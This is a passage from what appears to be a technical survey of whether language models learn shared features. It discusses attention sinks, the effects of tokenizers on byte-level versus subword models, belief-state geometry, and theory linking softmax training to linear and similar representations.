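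We know less about other optimizers, because these experiments used AdamW. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), Adam produced larger outliers than plain gradient descent, but that comparison used a small image classifier. Training the same language model once with AdamW and once with Muon would show whether massive activations depend on the optimizer, as readable last digits do.

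### Sinks in models without ordinary attention

Mamba, whose weights on earlier tokens do not have to sum to one, may be a counterexample. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) wrote the updates of Falcon-Mamba-7B as a table of weights on earlier tokens and found that the first token dominates, increasingly so in deeper layers. If this is an attention sink, sinks don't require softmax. But the study had to adapt the sink measure to Mamba, and it attributes the pattern to token vectors moving towards the first one rather than to spare weight, so a different mechanism may be producing a similar table.

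Results from models that mix attention with other layers tie massive activations more closely to attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) varied the share of full-attention layers in otherwise linear-attention models. When full-attention layers were rare, isolated spikes appeared just before them. As these layers became more common, the spikes merged and came to resemble the long plateau found in ordinary Transformers.

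### Diffusion models and the direction of reading

In a next-token model, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to, which makes it a natural place for a sink. Diffusion language models can attend in both directions, so studying them can show whether sinks need left-to-right prediction. Rulli and colleagues found sinks in all three of the diffusion models they examined, LLaDA-8B, Dream-7B and MMaDA-8B, which all use softmax attention. Only LLaDA is an independent test, because Dream started from the weights of a next-token model and MMaDA from those of LLaDA.

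LLaDA's sinks often form on punctuation, white space or end-of-text tokens, and many move or vanish as the model fills in the text. Dream's sinks tend to start at the rightmost masked token and move left. We might expect this if softmax creates the need for a sink and the direction of attention limits where it can be. To avoid this instability, *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes giving diffusion models a dedicated sink token, much like the extra key in Gu and colleagues' experiment.

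It is hard to compare how common sinks are in the two kinds of model. Rulli and colleagues define a sink as a token whose average attention exceeds that of the others by at least 3, which is impossible for weights that never exceed 1. If they mean 3 percentage points, their threshold is 0.03, which is much easier to pass than Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3.

The diffusion models also depended less on individual sinks. Blocking one lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems from 76% to 75% in LLaDA and from 82% to 79% in Dream. Blocking ten lowered LLaDA's accuracy to 55%. The training objective may not explain the contrast with Llama's collapse, because diffusion models also have two-way attention. They also fill in only the tokens they are most confident about at each step, which may postpone predictions that the missing sink has disrupted.

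### Sinks and features of content

Like the circle of months, sinks appear in models from different developers and are absent before training. When massive activations are present, sinks also resemble an ordinary feature, because a nearly constant vector marks the first position in every text. But this vector carries almost no information about the text's content. Sinks persist even on random tokens, so word associations cannot explain them. Rulli and colleagues also note that vision Transformers, which process images, have similar sinks.

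Sinks also differ from features of content in their effect on the loss. A small model with unnormalised sigmoid attention has almost no sinks and predicts text as well as one with softmax. But we would expect a model to predict text less well if it could not tell months apart or distinguish singular from plural subjects. So the evidence that the attention formula causes sinks gives us little reason to think that it causes features of content.

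Researchers could compare the two kinds of feature directly by training several seeds of a softmax model and of an unnormalised sigmoid model on the same text, then matching their SAE features. If the features matched as well across the two attention formulas as across seeds, the formula would determine where heads put their spare attention weight but have little effect on what the models represent about the text.

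## Different tokenizers and byte-level models

The experiments on attention formulas and the comparison of Pythia and Mamba kept the tokenizer fixed. Changing the tokenizer changes the units a model reads and predicts but not the text itself, so it tests whether a shared feature depends on the text or on a particular way of splitting it. It also makes features harder to match, because the two models no longer have activations at the same points in the text.

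### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

Most large language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm starts with single characters or bytes and finds the most common pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text. It merges that pair into a new unit and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

Suppose the sample contains "snow" six times, "slow" four times, "snowy" three times and "snap" twice. The letters "o" and "w" appear side by side 13 times, more than any other pair, so the first merge creates "ow". The second merge joins "s" and "n", which appear together 11 times, and the third joins "sn" and "ow", which appear together nine times, to create "snow". After these three merges, the tokenizer splits "snowy" into "snow" and "y", but "slow" into "s", "l" and "ow".

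*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how other tokenizers differ. WordPiece picks the merges that make the sample most probable, while Unigram starts with a large set of candidate tokens and removes the least useful ones. Most tokenizers first split the text at spaces, so "New York" cannot become one token. The vocabulary also depends on the sample. A common typo such as "teh" may get its own token if the sample is raw web text but not if it is edited prose.

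Two tokenizers can split the same text in different places. The Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" means "day count". Without the space, Google's multilingual BERT tokenizer splits it into "gün", "s", "ay" and "ısı", while Llama 3.2's splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı".

### Matching activations over the same characters

The correlation score for SAE features compares two models' activations token by token, which is impossible when their tokenizers split the text differently. For example, one tokenizer might keep "gün" ("day") whole while another splits it into "gü" and "n". In a left-to-right model that uses the second tokenizer, the vector at "gü" cannot reflect the "n" that follows.

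Researchers can instead compare activations over the same span of characters. They look for the shortest stretches of text that start and end at a token boundary in both models, which in this case are "güns", "ay" and "ısı". If $T_A(S)$ is the set of model A's tokens in span $S$, the average strength of feature $i$ over the span is

$$\bar f_i^A(S)=\frac{1}{|T_A(S)|}\sum_{t\in T_A(S)} f_i^A(t).$$

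They then correlate these averages between models across many spans. Take a feature for "day", with invented strengths, in models with the two tokenizers above and in a model that reads bytes (the letter "ü" takes two):

| Model | Strength at each position in "güns" | Average | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gün", "s" | 6, 4 | 5 | 4 |
| "gü", "ns" | 0, 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Single bytes | 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 | 2 | 5 |

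All three models detect the day, but the average is lower when the pieces are smaller. This affects the correlation because words differ in how many pieces they have, so their averages don't all fall by the same fraction, as they would under a simple change of scale.

Ognev and colleagues avoided the problem by using only the last token of each span when they built a common dictionary for four models. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses the first piece of each word, because averaging may dilute a feature. That choice is risky in a left-to-right model, which has not yet read the rest of the word when it processes the first piece. A careful comparison would report results from more than one method.

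Using the last token also has a drawback, because it ignores every token inside a span, where the two tokenizers disagree and where we most expect the features to differ. The agreement that Ognev and colleagues found between the four models therefore applies only where all four tokenizers have a boundary.

### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters, each with a tokenizer taken from an existing model. The vocabularies range from 259 entries, for ByT5's byte-level tokenizer, to more than 250,000. The models share the Llama architecture, a training mixture of texts in five languages, and their starting weights, including the embeddings of tokens that appear in several vocabularies.

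Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, but the amount of text varied with the tokenizer, from roughly 100 gigabytes with ByT5's to 471 with Gemma 2's. Altıntaş and colleagues also trained four models on equal amounts of text, and concluded that the amount affects accuracy on ordinary questions but does not explain the differences described below.

The models answered easy multiple-choice questions, such as one about the capital of France, and altered versions with typing errors, missing accents or unusual formatting. Losses of accuracy are reported in relative terms, so a model that falls from 80% to 60% has lost 25%.

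| Tokenizer | Average loss of accuracy (%) | English spelling and grammar errors (%) | Styled Unicode letters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 17 | 8 | 51 |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 22 | 4 | 53 |
| XGLM | 22 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 | 26 | 11 | 59 |
| Tekken | 27 | 18 | 54 |
| Mean of all 14 | 24 | 11 | 53 |

Some of these differences are easy to explain. XGLM's tokenizer converts styled letters to ordinary ones before the model reads them. A misspelling changes only a few of the bytes the ByT5-style model receives, whereas a subword tokenizer may break the misspelled word into unfamiliar pieces. TokenMonster's lead is more surprising, because its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and comes entirely from English. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it helps to give a word the same tokens in different settings, for example with or without a space before it. However, the TokenMonster model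 was less accurate on the unaltered questions, so it had less accuracy to lose.

Size mattered little. Models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with the same tokenizer lost 26%, 26% and 22%.

The main results cover the models' answers but not their internal features. A model may fail on a misspelled word because it lacks a feature that another model has, or because the misspelling no longer activates a feature that both models share. The 14 models are available for comparing features, but their common starting weights could make them more alike than models trained from different seeds. In that case, the usual baseline, the similarity between models trained from different seeds, would be too low.

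The effect of a tokenizer also depends on the language. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained models with 54 tokenizers and measured their loss in 31 languages. In every language the loss varied more between tokenizers than between seeds, and it tended to vary most in languages with little training text. Sixteen of the tokenizers were each the best for at least one language. The tokenizer and the data therefore interact, at least in their effect on prediction.

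### How subword models rebuild words

A model that receives "snowy" as "snow" and "y" has to combine the pieces to represent the word. If models do this in their early layers, their later layers could contain similar features whichever tokenizer they use.

In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), Kaplan and colleagues found evidence that models rebuild words from their pieces early on. They could recover the whole word from the activations at its last piece, starting in the early to middle layers. In the same year, Feucht and colleagues found that early layers erase information about the preceding tokens from the last position of a multi-token word, as if the word had replaced its pieces. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traced parts of the process without running the model on any text, using only its weights.

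In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) identified the components responsible in Llama 2 7B. They took 8,933 English words that the tokenizer stores as single tokens and split each into two pieces. Near the end of the network, they compared the vector at the second piece with the vector for the intact word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or".

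The words "po" + "or" and "err" + "or" share their second piece, so any difference between them must come from the first. When Busigin and Pinter copied the output of the second attention layer from "poor" into "error", the final vector moved towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between a failed and a successful reconstruction. In pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food" (both starting with "fo"), copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the MLP in the same layer closed 53%. Attention thus brings information about the first piece to the second, and the MLP combines the two.

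The same division of labour appeared in twelve models from eight families. Rebuilding took one to five layers in models that encode position by rotating vectors, and five to ten in models that learn a vector for each position.

The model doesn't always rebuild a split word successfully. Its top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time for the best-rebuilt fifth of the words, but 24% of the time for the worst fifth. These failures probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, since the tokenizer would rarely produce such splits. But traces of the tokenizer can also persist with normal splits, as they do for two-token US state names in Gemma 2 2B.

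### Word-like units in byte models

A model that reads bytes has to learn from the text which letters belong together. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined how a byte model with a billion parameters does this. They had it copy short phrases, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily", with and without spaces, and recorded which earlier positions it attended to while copying each byte.

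In the middle layers, attention concentrated near the ends of the original words, even when the phrase had no spaces. The model kept attending to the same position while copying several bytes in a row. These positions seem to hold information about the preceding letters, as the last token of a split word does in a subword model.

Attention patterns alone do not show that this collected information is enough for later processing. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested that by forcing some layers to work with fewer vectors:

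1. A smaller byte model read the prompt. Bytes that it found hard to predict marked the start of a new span, with about one span for every four bytes.
2. Within a chosen range of layers, the large model received one vector per span, the average of the vectors at the span's bytes.
3. After the last of these layers, each byte kept its original vector $h_i$ and gained the change $\Delta$ that the layers had computed for the most recently completed span, so that $\hat h_i=h_i+\Delta_{j(i)}$.

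The procedure shortened only the prompt and left newly generated bytes separate. When it covered layers 21 to 27, a quarter of the model's 28 layers, scores on spelling, knowledge and image-reading tasks stayed close to normal without retraining. Covering earlier layers lowered scores more, and performance recovered only when the range started around layer 17 or later.

The same treatment badly damaged a subword model in almost every range of layers. Wang, Luo and colleagues conclude that tolerance of pooling is a property of the byte model. But the comparison is uneven because four subword tokens cover about 18 bytes on average. The subword model's averages therefore covered several words, while the byte model's covered roughly one short word or part of a longer one.

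The test also lacks a control with arbitrary boundaries. If spans of four bytes cut at random worked equally well, the positions of the boundaries would not matter. Skipping layers 21 to 27 altogether would help show whether the scores hold up simply because these layers contribute little to the tasks. The result shows that late layers can work at a coarser scale than single bytes, but it is weaker evidence that they work with words.

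The copying test is better evidence that word-like units come from the text, because no tokenizer marked the word ends. However, the model had other help combining neighbouring letters, although none of it marked where words end. It received extra embeddings for sequences of five to eight bytes, and its convolutions covered 16 bytes instead of the four tokens used in the subword model. During the first 30% of training, it read and predicted bytes in groups of four. The training text also contained spaces, so the model could have learned the words from them before it processed a phrase without any. Chinese, which is written without spaces, would be a stricter test.

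Differences in predictability could explain why a model would learn such units. After "quie", the next letter is almost certain, but after a complete word many continuations are possible. The model's loss was at most 0.1 bits for 57% of bytes and above 4 bits for 7%. The hard bytes were concentrated near the boundaries. Two other byte models with different architectures, BLT and H-Net, had almost the same distribution of losses. When Wang, Luo and colleagues averaged the byte losses over the pieces that a subword tokenizer would produce, the distribution closely matched that of their subword model. BPE builds its vocabulary from the same regularities, since letters that predict each other also tend to occur together often.

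### What a tokenizer adds

If byte models can learn these units, a tokenizer may mainly help by supplying them from the start. Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026) tested seven possible benefits of tokenization in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, adding each one separately to a byte model with 1.7 billion parameters. In most experiments, they added the benefit for 50,000 steps, then returned to ordinary training.

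| Benefit added to the byte model | Effect on validation loss |
|---|---|
| About 70 million extra embedding parameters | Small improvement |
| Four times as much text per step | Large improvement, which lasted after the return to ordinary training |
| Markers where subwords start | Improvement, which remained without the markers |
| Markers where subwords end | Larger improvement, but only while the markers were present |
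| Positions counted in subwords instead of bytes | Improvement while present, with little lasting effect |
| Loss averaged per subword | Very little change |
| Predicting the next subword instead of the next byte | Worse |

The result for end markers is partly an artefact. A tokenizer must look ahead to find where a subword ends, so the marker gives information about the next byte, often that it is a space. Start markers don't give this information, yet the model trained with them still had an advantage in predicting text after Gigant and colleagues removed them. This suggests that the markers had helped it learn something lasting about how text divides into units.

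This makes it harder to separate the tokenizer from the data. The markers came from Llama 3's tokenizer, which reflects how often letter sequences occur in a large corpus. A subword model has this information before training starts, while a byte model has to learn it. But these experiments measured only loss, so we don't know whether the markers changed which features the model learned or just how quickly it learned them.

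### The missing comparison of features

A brief search of arXiv found no study that trained SAEs on byte and subword models with matched data. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) trained models of the same width and depth on the same bytes in the same order, but compared their predictions and task scores, not their features. *Bolmo* (2025) offers another possible pair because it converted an existing subword model to bytes, using less than 1% of a typical training budget. But the converted model inherits the original's weights, so features common to both would not show that separately trained models learn the same features.

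According to Altıntaş and colleagues, a 2025 probing study by Dang and colleagues compared ByT5, a byte-level model, with mT5, a subword model with the same architecture and data. ByT5 needed more layers to encode morphological information (such as word endings). We would expect this if a byte model has to assemble words before it can represent their grammar. A comparison at equal depth could therefore miss a feature that both models have.

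What a model learns about spelling depends more strongly on the tokenizer. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) found that probes can detect which letters a subword token contains, more accurately in shorter tokens, although the model never sees the letters separately. Using this information is harder for the model. In Wang, Luo and colleagues' tests, the billion-parameter subword model spelled 69% of real words correctly and the byte model 99.8%, even though both had trained on similar tasks. On random strings, which a tokenizer tends to cut into short pieces, the subword model reached 99.6%. Byte models can have the same weakness if they group letters early. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026), models that used attention between characters throughout did much better on such tasks than those that used it mostly between words.

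Many SAE features also depend directly on the vocabulary. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that a single token was enough to activate 76% of the features in one layer of GPT-2. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), the directions of single-token features had an average cosine similarity of 0.67 with their token's embedding, compared with 0.39 for features that respond to several unrelated things. The similarity fell in later layers. A byte model has no embedding for "December", so it would have to build any equivalent feature from eight bytes.

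Researchers who make the missing comparison will have to decide what counts as equally well trained. The usual measure for models with different tokenizers is bits per byte, the total loss on a text divided by its length in bytes. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, show that this measure favours some tokenizers before any learning has taken place. If an untrained model gives every token the same probability, then

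$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}\times\log_2 V,$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 256 possible bytes the result is 8. With the 49,152 tokens of Wang, Luo and colleagues' subword model, which cover 4.56 bytes each on average, it is about 3.4, although neither model has learned anything. Bits per byte still measures fairly how well two models predict a text, but two models with equal scores need not have learned equally much.

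### Which features survive a change of tokenizer

On present evidence, features fall into three groups, but no one has matched a feature in the first group between a byte model and a subword model.

| Feature | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One vector for a whole word | Subword models build it at the last piece; a byte model collects similar information near word ends | Survives, though nobody has matched the vectors between models |
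| Features in the common dictionary of Ognev and colleagues | Shared by four models with different tokenizers | Survive where the tokenizers have a common boundary |
| Circle of months | Found in models with different subword tokenizers | Survives between subword tokenizers; untested in byte models |
| SAE features for single tokens | Their directions lie close to token embeddings | Tied to the vocabulary |
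| Split between one-token and two-token state names | Found in Gemma 2 2B | Tied to token boundaries |
| Last digits learned from sums alone | Appeared with three-digit tokens but not with single-token numbers | Tied to token boundaries |
| Letters within a word | Readable in subword models, but much easier for byte models to use | Partly tied to token boundaries |
| Singular and plural subjects, or the circuit that finds a repeated name | No matched comparison of byte and subword models found | Untested |

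The circle of months would be a good first test because the data account clearly predicts that a byte model should form the same circle once it has read the last letter of each name. "December" is as closely associated with "ski" in bytes as in tokens. The circle might appear several layers later than in a subword model, so researchers should look for it at every layer. If a well-trained byte model had no such circle, seasonal associations in the text would not be enough to produce one, and the tokenizer would be part of the cause.

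## What next-token prediction requires a model to represent

The experiments so far varied the text, network, optimizer and tokenizer, but nearly every language model in them learned by predicting the next token. This shared objective could explain why the models learn the same features, if predicting well requires a model to represent certain information regardless of its architecture.

### The argument from optimal prediction

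The argument has four steps:

1. The true probabilities of the next token minimise the cross-entropy loss.
2. Well-trained models come close to this minimum.
3. To get there, a model must carry forward whatever past information changes the prediction.
4. Good models of the same text therefore carry the same information.

The first premise is a mathematical fact. If $p$ is the true distribution of the next token $s$ after a context $c$, and $p_\theta$ the model's, the expected loss is

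$$-\sum_s p(s\mid c)\log p_\theta(s\mid c)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the token is and does not depend on the model. The second term is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. For a fair coin, the entropy is 0.69. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 has an expected loss of 1.20, so the second term is 0.51.

Even when the premises hold, the loss alone does not determine the weights, because many different weights can reach this minimum. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) gives conditions under which a linear model can attain the entropy bound and identifies which of the many solutions gradient descent selects.

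The second premise is harder to check because nobody knows the exact entropy of English. One indirect test is whether separately trained models agree, since models at the minimum would all make the same predictions. Fehlauer and colleagues compared Pythia runs and found that the runs agreed closely on tokens that the finished models found very easy to predict, but less on tokens with a loss above about one bit. The premise is therefore more plausible for the easy parts of a text than for the hard ones.

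### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and flips it repeatedly. One coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1. A network learns to predict each flip from the previous ones.

At first, the probability of heads is 0.5. After one head, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9 that this is the heads-biased coin, so the probability of another head is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. A second head raises the probability that the coin is heads-biased to 0.988 and the probability of another head to about 0.890. A head and a tail cancel out, so H and HTH must lead to the same prediction.

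| Flips so far | Heads minus tails | Log-odds of the heads-biased coin | Belief in the heads-biased coin | Probability that the next flip is heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H | 1 | 2.20 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| HTH | 1 | 2.20 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| HH | 2 | 4.39 | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| HHH | 3 | 6.59 | 0.999 | 0.899 |

A network could store the count, the log-odds or the belief and predict equally well, since each determines the other two, but the geometry would differ. Every head changes the count by one fixed amount and the log-odds by another, while the belief moves by 0.4 for the first head and by only 0.01 for the third. A linear probe could therefore read the count exactly from the log-odds, but not from the belief.

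The network may also store more than it needs, such as the order of the flips. The loss requires the same prediction after H and HTH, but not the same activations. It determines the minimum information the network must have, but not how the network stores it.

### Belief states in small networks

A hidden Markov model extends the coin example by letting the hidden state change. At each step, the process emits a token and moves to a new hidden state, with fixed probabilities. An ideal observer holds a belief state, a list $\eta$ of the probabilities of all the hidden states, and updates it after each token $x$:

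$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}.$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process, starting in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The vector $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small Transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief about the hidden state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the beliefs reproduced this pattern, including on inputs left out of the fit. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed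 to a point.

Their second process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit does not help predict the second, but a model needs it to predict the third. Predicting a whole sequence well can therefore require information that does not help predict the next token.

The Transformer did represent such distinctions. Distances between its representations matched distances between the ideal beliefs with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. But the full geometry of the beliefs could be read only from all the layers together. The last layer can discard differences that do not affect the next token.

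A recurrent network has to keep the first bit in its state, but a Transformer can retrieve it later, so the third premise is less certain for Transformers, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite a Transformer with weights chosen by hand by Rick Goldstein, which solves the task perfectly even though its belief states are not linearly readable. The task therefore doesn't require the linear format, which must come from training.

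Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, repeated the test with Transformers, LSTMs and two other kinds of recurrent network, all run on ordinary computers. They used Mess3 and two processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate, though a few continuously varying numbers are enough to predict them. In the Bloch Walk, the ideal observer's beliefs lie on a disc and can be described with the mathematics of a single quantum bit. In the Moon process, they lie on curved lines.

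Riechers and colleagues measured the similarities between beliefs in Transformers and LSTMs after fitting a linear map. These similarities matched the predicted ones with an $R^2$ of 0.99 to 1.00, compared with 0.36 to 0.88 for an observer that remembers only the last three tokens. Untrained networks fitted much worse. Because the linear fit came first, these results show that the networks share linearly readable information, but not that they arrange it at the same distances.

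This LSTM succeeded, whereas the LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained on ordinary text had no readable last digits. The two results are compatible if the small processes were easy enough for every network to approach the best possible loss. On ordinary text, some networks may stay far from that loss and miss features that a better predictor would have.

Linear fits should also be compared with fits to an untrained network. *Beliefs in feedback (2026)* trained a Transformer on the output of interacting processes, and probes recovered the beliefs with an $R^2$ of at least 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 after. An untrained network's activations already depend on the recent tokens, which can be enough to estimate the beliefs roughly.

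### Belief states in large language models

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six public models trained on ordinary text. The models were given sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them designed for the study. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer.

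The models were not ideal predictors. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. Linear readouts from its activations often predicted the next letter better than the model did, so the activations contained information that its output did not use.

The scores overstate how much belief information the models hold. Balcells and colleagues obtained surprisingly high scores even from sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before. For most processes, the full sequences still scored higher, and the size of the gap tracked the theory's prediction. For two of the four families of processes, the activations also contained more information about the beliefs than the true next-letter probabilities did.

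Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief encoded at the last ten positions with another one. Doing this in the final third of the layers moved the model's predictions towards those that the new belief implied. Inserting an unrelated belief did not. The models therefore use at least part of the representation. But next-letter probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the replacement may work only through the part of the representation that determines those probabilities. It remains unclear whether the models use the rest for later predictions.

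There is less evidence from natural text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text (2026)* hid a variable with eight states in natural-looking text and found that a linear map could read the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to those states from the trained model's residual stream. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* searched for belief states in pretrained language models without planting a variable. It found only one group of features that both prediction and intervention supported interpreting as belief states.

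### Why concepts might become directions

If the loss doesn't determine the format of a model's representations, it can't explain on its own why so many features are directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) attributes this to the loss together with gradient descent.

A language model gives each context $x$ a final vector $f(x)$ and each possible next token $y$ an output vector $g(y)$. It converts their inner products into probabilities with a softmax, so

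$$\log\frac{p(\text{king}\mid x)}{p(\text{queen}\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\bigl(g(\text{king})-g(\text{queen})\bigr).$$

Suppose the male word is 1.5 times as likely as the female one in every context that leaves gender open, whether the pair is "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Subtracting the female word's output vector from the male word's then gives a difference for each pair, and both differences must have an inner product of $\log 1.5$ with the vector of every such context. As far as these contexts can distinguish them, the two differences are equal and gender has a single direction.

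This step depends on the data, because real odds vary with the context. The second argument does not need equal odds. Some contexts determine the gender, so the wrong word should have a probability of zero. A softmax never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the score of the wrong word down relative to the right one. If the context vectors stay fixed, separating male contexts from female ones is the same classification problem for every pair of words. Gradient descent on this problem converges to the direction with the widest margin, so the differences for all the pairs gradually align.

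Jiang and colleagues prove this only for a simplified part of the training problem. They assume that all concepts are yes-or-no properties and that each token has a definite value for every concept. The circle of months breaks the first assumption, and the ambiguous word "May" breaks the second. They also give each context its own freely adjustable vector, so no architecture limits what the model can learn. Their theorems cover only the final context vectors and the output vectors, not the earlier layers.

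In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies, the difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. Linearity therefore did not require a special pattern in the data. It also did not require reading from left to right, since the models learned by filling in hidden entries in lists of zeros and ones. These results support softmax cross-entropy as a cause more than next-token prediction.

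In Llama 2 7B, the average difference between the representations of French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned better with differences between related output tokens than with differences between tokens for unrelated concepts. The alignment was weaker than in the simulations, as we would expect if the theory leaves out much of what shapes a real model.

### When equal predictions imply similar representations

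The same softmax formula limits how much two models' final vectors can differ. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from the fact that, for a reference token $y_0$,

$$f(x)\cdot\bigl(g(y)-g(y_0)\bigr)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}.$$

If two models make identical predictions, the right-hand side is the same for both. With enough tokens whose vectors point in different directions, we can solve these equations for $f(x)$. The same linear map $A$ must then relate the two models' final vectors in every context, $f(x)=Af'(x)$. This result requires the vectors in both models to have the same number of dimensions, and it applies to masked models such as BERT as well as to GPT-2.

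In the coin example, the last layer must therefore contain the log-odds of the next flip, which are 1.52 after H and 2.09 after HH. This holds whether the earlier layers store the count, the log-odds of the coin or the belief.

Real models agree only approximately in their predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that this does not guarantee similar representations. They constructed two models with differently arranged output vectors, then lengthened all of those vectors. Both models then assigned nearly all probability to the same answers, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. Their context vectors remained almost completely unrelated, with an average canonical correlation of about 0.001, where 1 would mean a perfect linear match.

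The divergence barely reflects the difference because it weights each token by its probability. After "The month after February is", one model might give "spaceship" a probability of one in a billion, while another model gives it one in a trillion. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by 6.9, which the final vectors have to reflect, but this difference adds less than 0.00000001 to the divergence.

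Nielsen and colleagues propose a stricter distance that compares log-probabilities without this weighting. If two models are within $\varepsilon$ of each other on it, their dissimilarity is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. Dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so for Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0002. This makes it of little use for real language models.

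They also trained an image classifier twice, with only two dimensions in its final layer. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the divergence between the two models' predictions was about 1.1. This shows that equally good models can differ, but it doesn't show that models with nearly identical predictions can have different representations. Two dimensions also leave little room to place each class near all the classes it resembles. In a separate test on artificial data, wider networks made more similar predictions and had more similar representations.

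Next-token prediction constrains earlier layers even less. In a network with two linear layers, the second can undo a change of coordinates made by the first. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every optimal solution for such a network. In a task that placed items in a hierarchy, they found a perfect solution whose hidden vectors formed the shape of an elephant. The hidden layer can also carry input details irrelevant to the task, as long as the next layer cancels them.

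Requiring robustness to noise in the weights ruled out such solutions, but requiring good generalisation or robustness to noise in the inputs did not. The similarities between inputs are also unique among the solutions with the smallest total squared weights. If training favours small or robust weights, it can therefore determine the geometry that the loss leaves open. This supports the account based on inductive bias, although the exact results cover only two-layer linear networks.

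A language model's next prediction depends on only a small part of its activations. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams (2026)* estimates that the final readout uses fewer than 20 effective dimensions out of thousands on constrained prompts. Later positions can still use some of the other dimensions through attention. How a network computes its final representation may also depend on its architecture. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations (2025)* describes how attention shapes the intermediate steps a Transformer takes to build belief states that recurrent networks also represent.

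### Separating the objective from the data

The optimality argument does not show that the objective alone determines what a model represents, because the data define the optimum. Riechers and colleagues varied the data and the architecture but kept the objective fixed. When they replaced the Mess3 process with the Bloch Walk, the geometry of the representations changed from a fractal in a triangle to points on a disc. Their experiments show that the process generating the data determines what good predictors represent, and that several architectures can learn that representation.

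The objective still matters, because it determines which parts of the data the network needs. A network trained on the same coin flips only to repeat the latest one can treat H and TTH alike, since both end in heads. A network trained to predict the next flip must distinguish them, because heads has a probability of 0.82 after H and 0.18 after TTH. The data and the objective interact here, as they do in word embeddings.

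Shai and colleagues expect that a model trained to predict several future tokens at once would need the same belief states as one trained on next-token prediction, but would spread them differently across its layers.

Next-token, masked and diffusion training all reward a model for giving high probability to the actual tokens of a text. A perfect model trained in any of these ways would have probabilities consistent with the same distribution over whole texts. But each method trains the model to estimate different conditional probabilities, because each gives it a different part of the text to predict from.

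In the process with two random bits and a third that depends on them, a next-token model that knows where each group of three begins can be certain only of the third bit, which it predicts from the first two. A masked model with the same knowledge can work out any one bit from the other two. It can therefore determine the second bit exactly from the first and third, while the next-token model has no access to the third bit yet and can do no better than a probability of one half.

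## Masked prediction against next-token prediction

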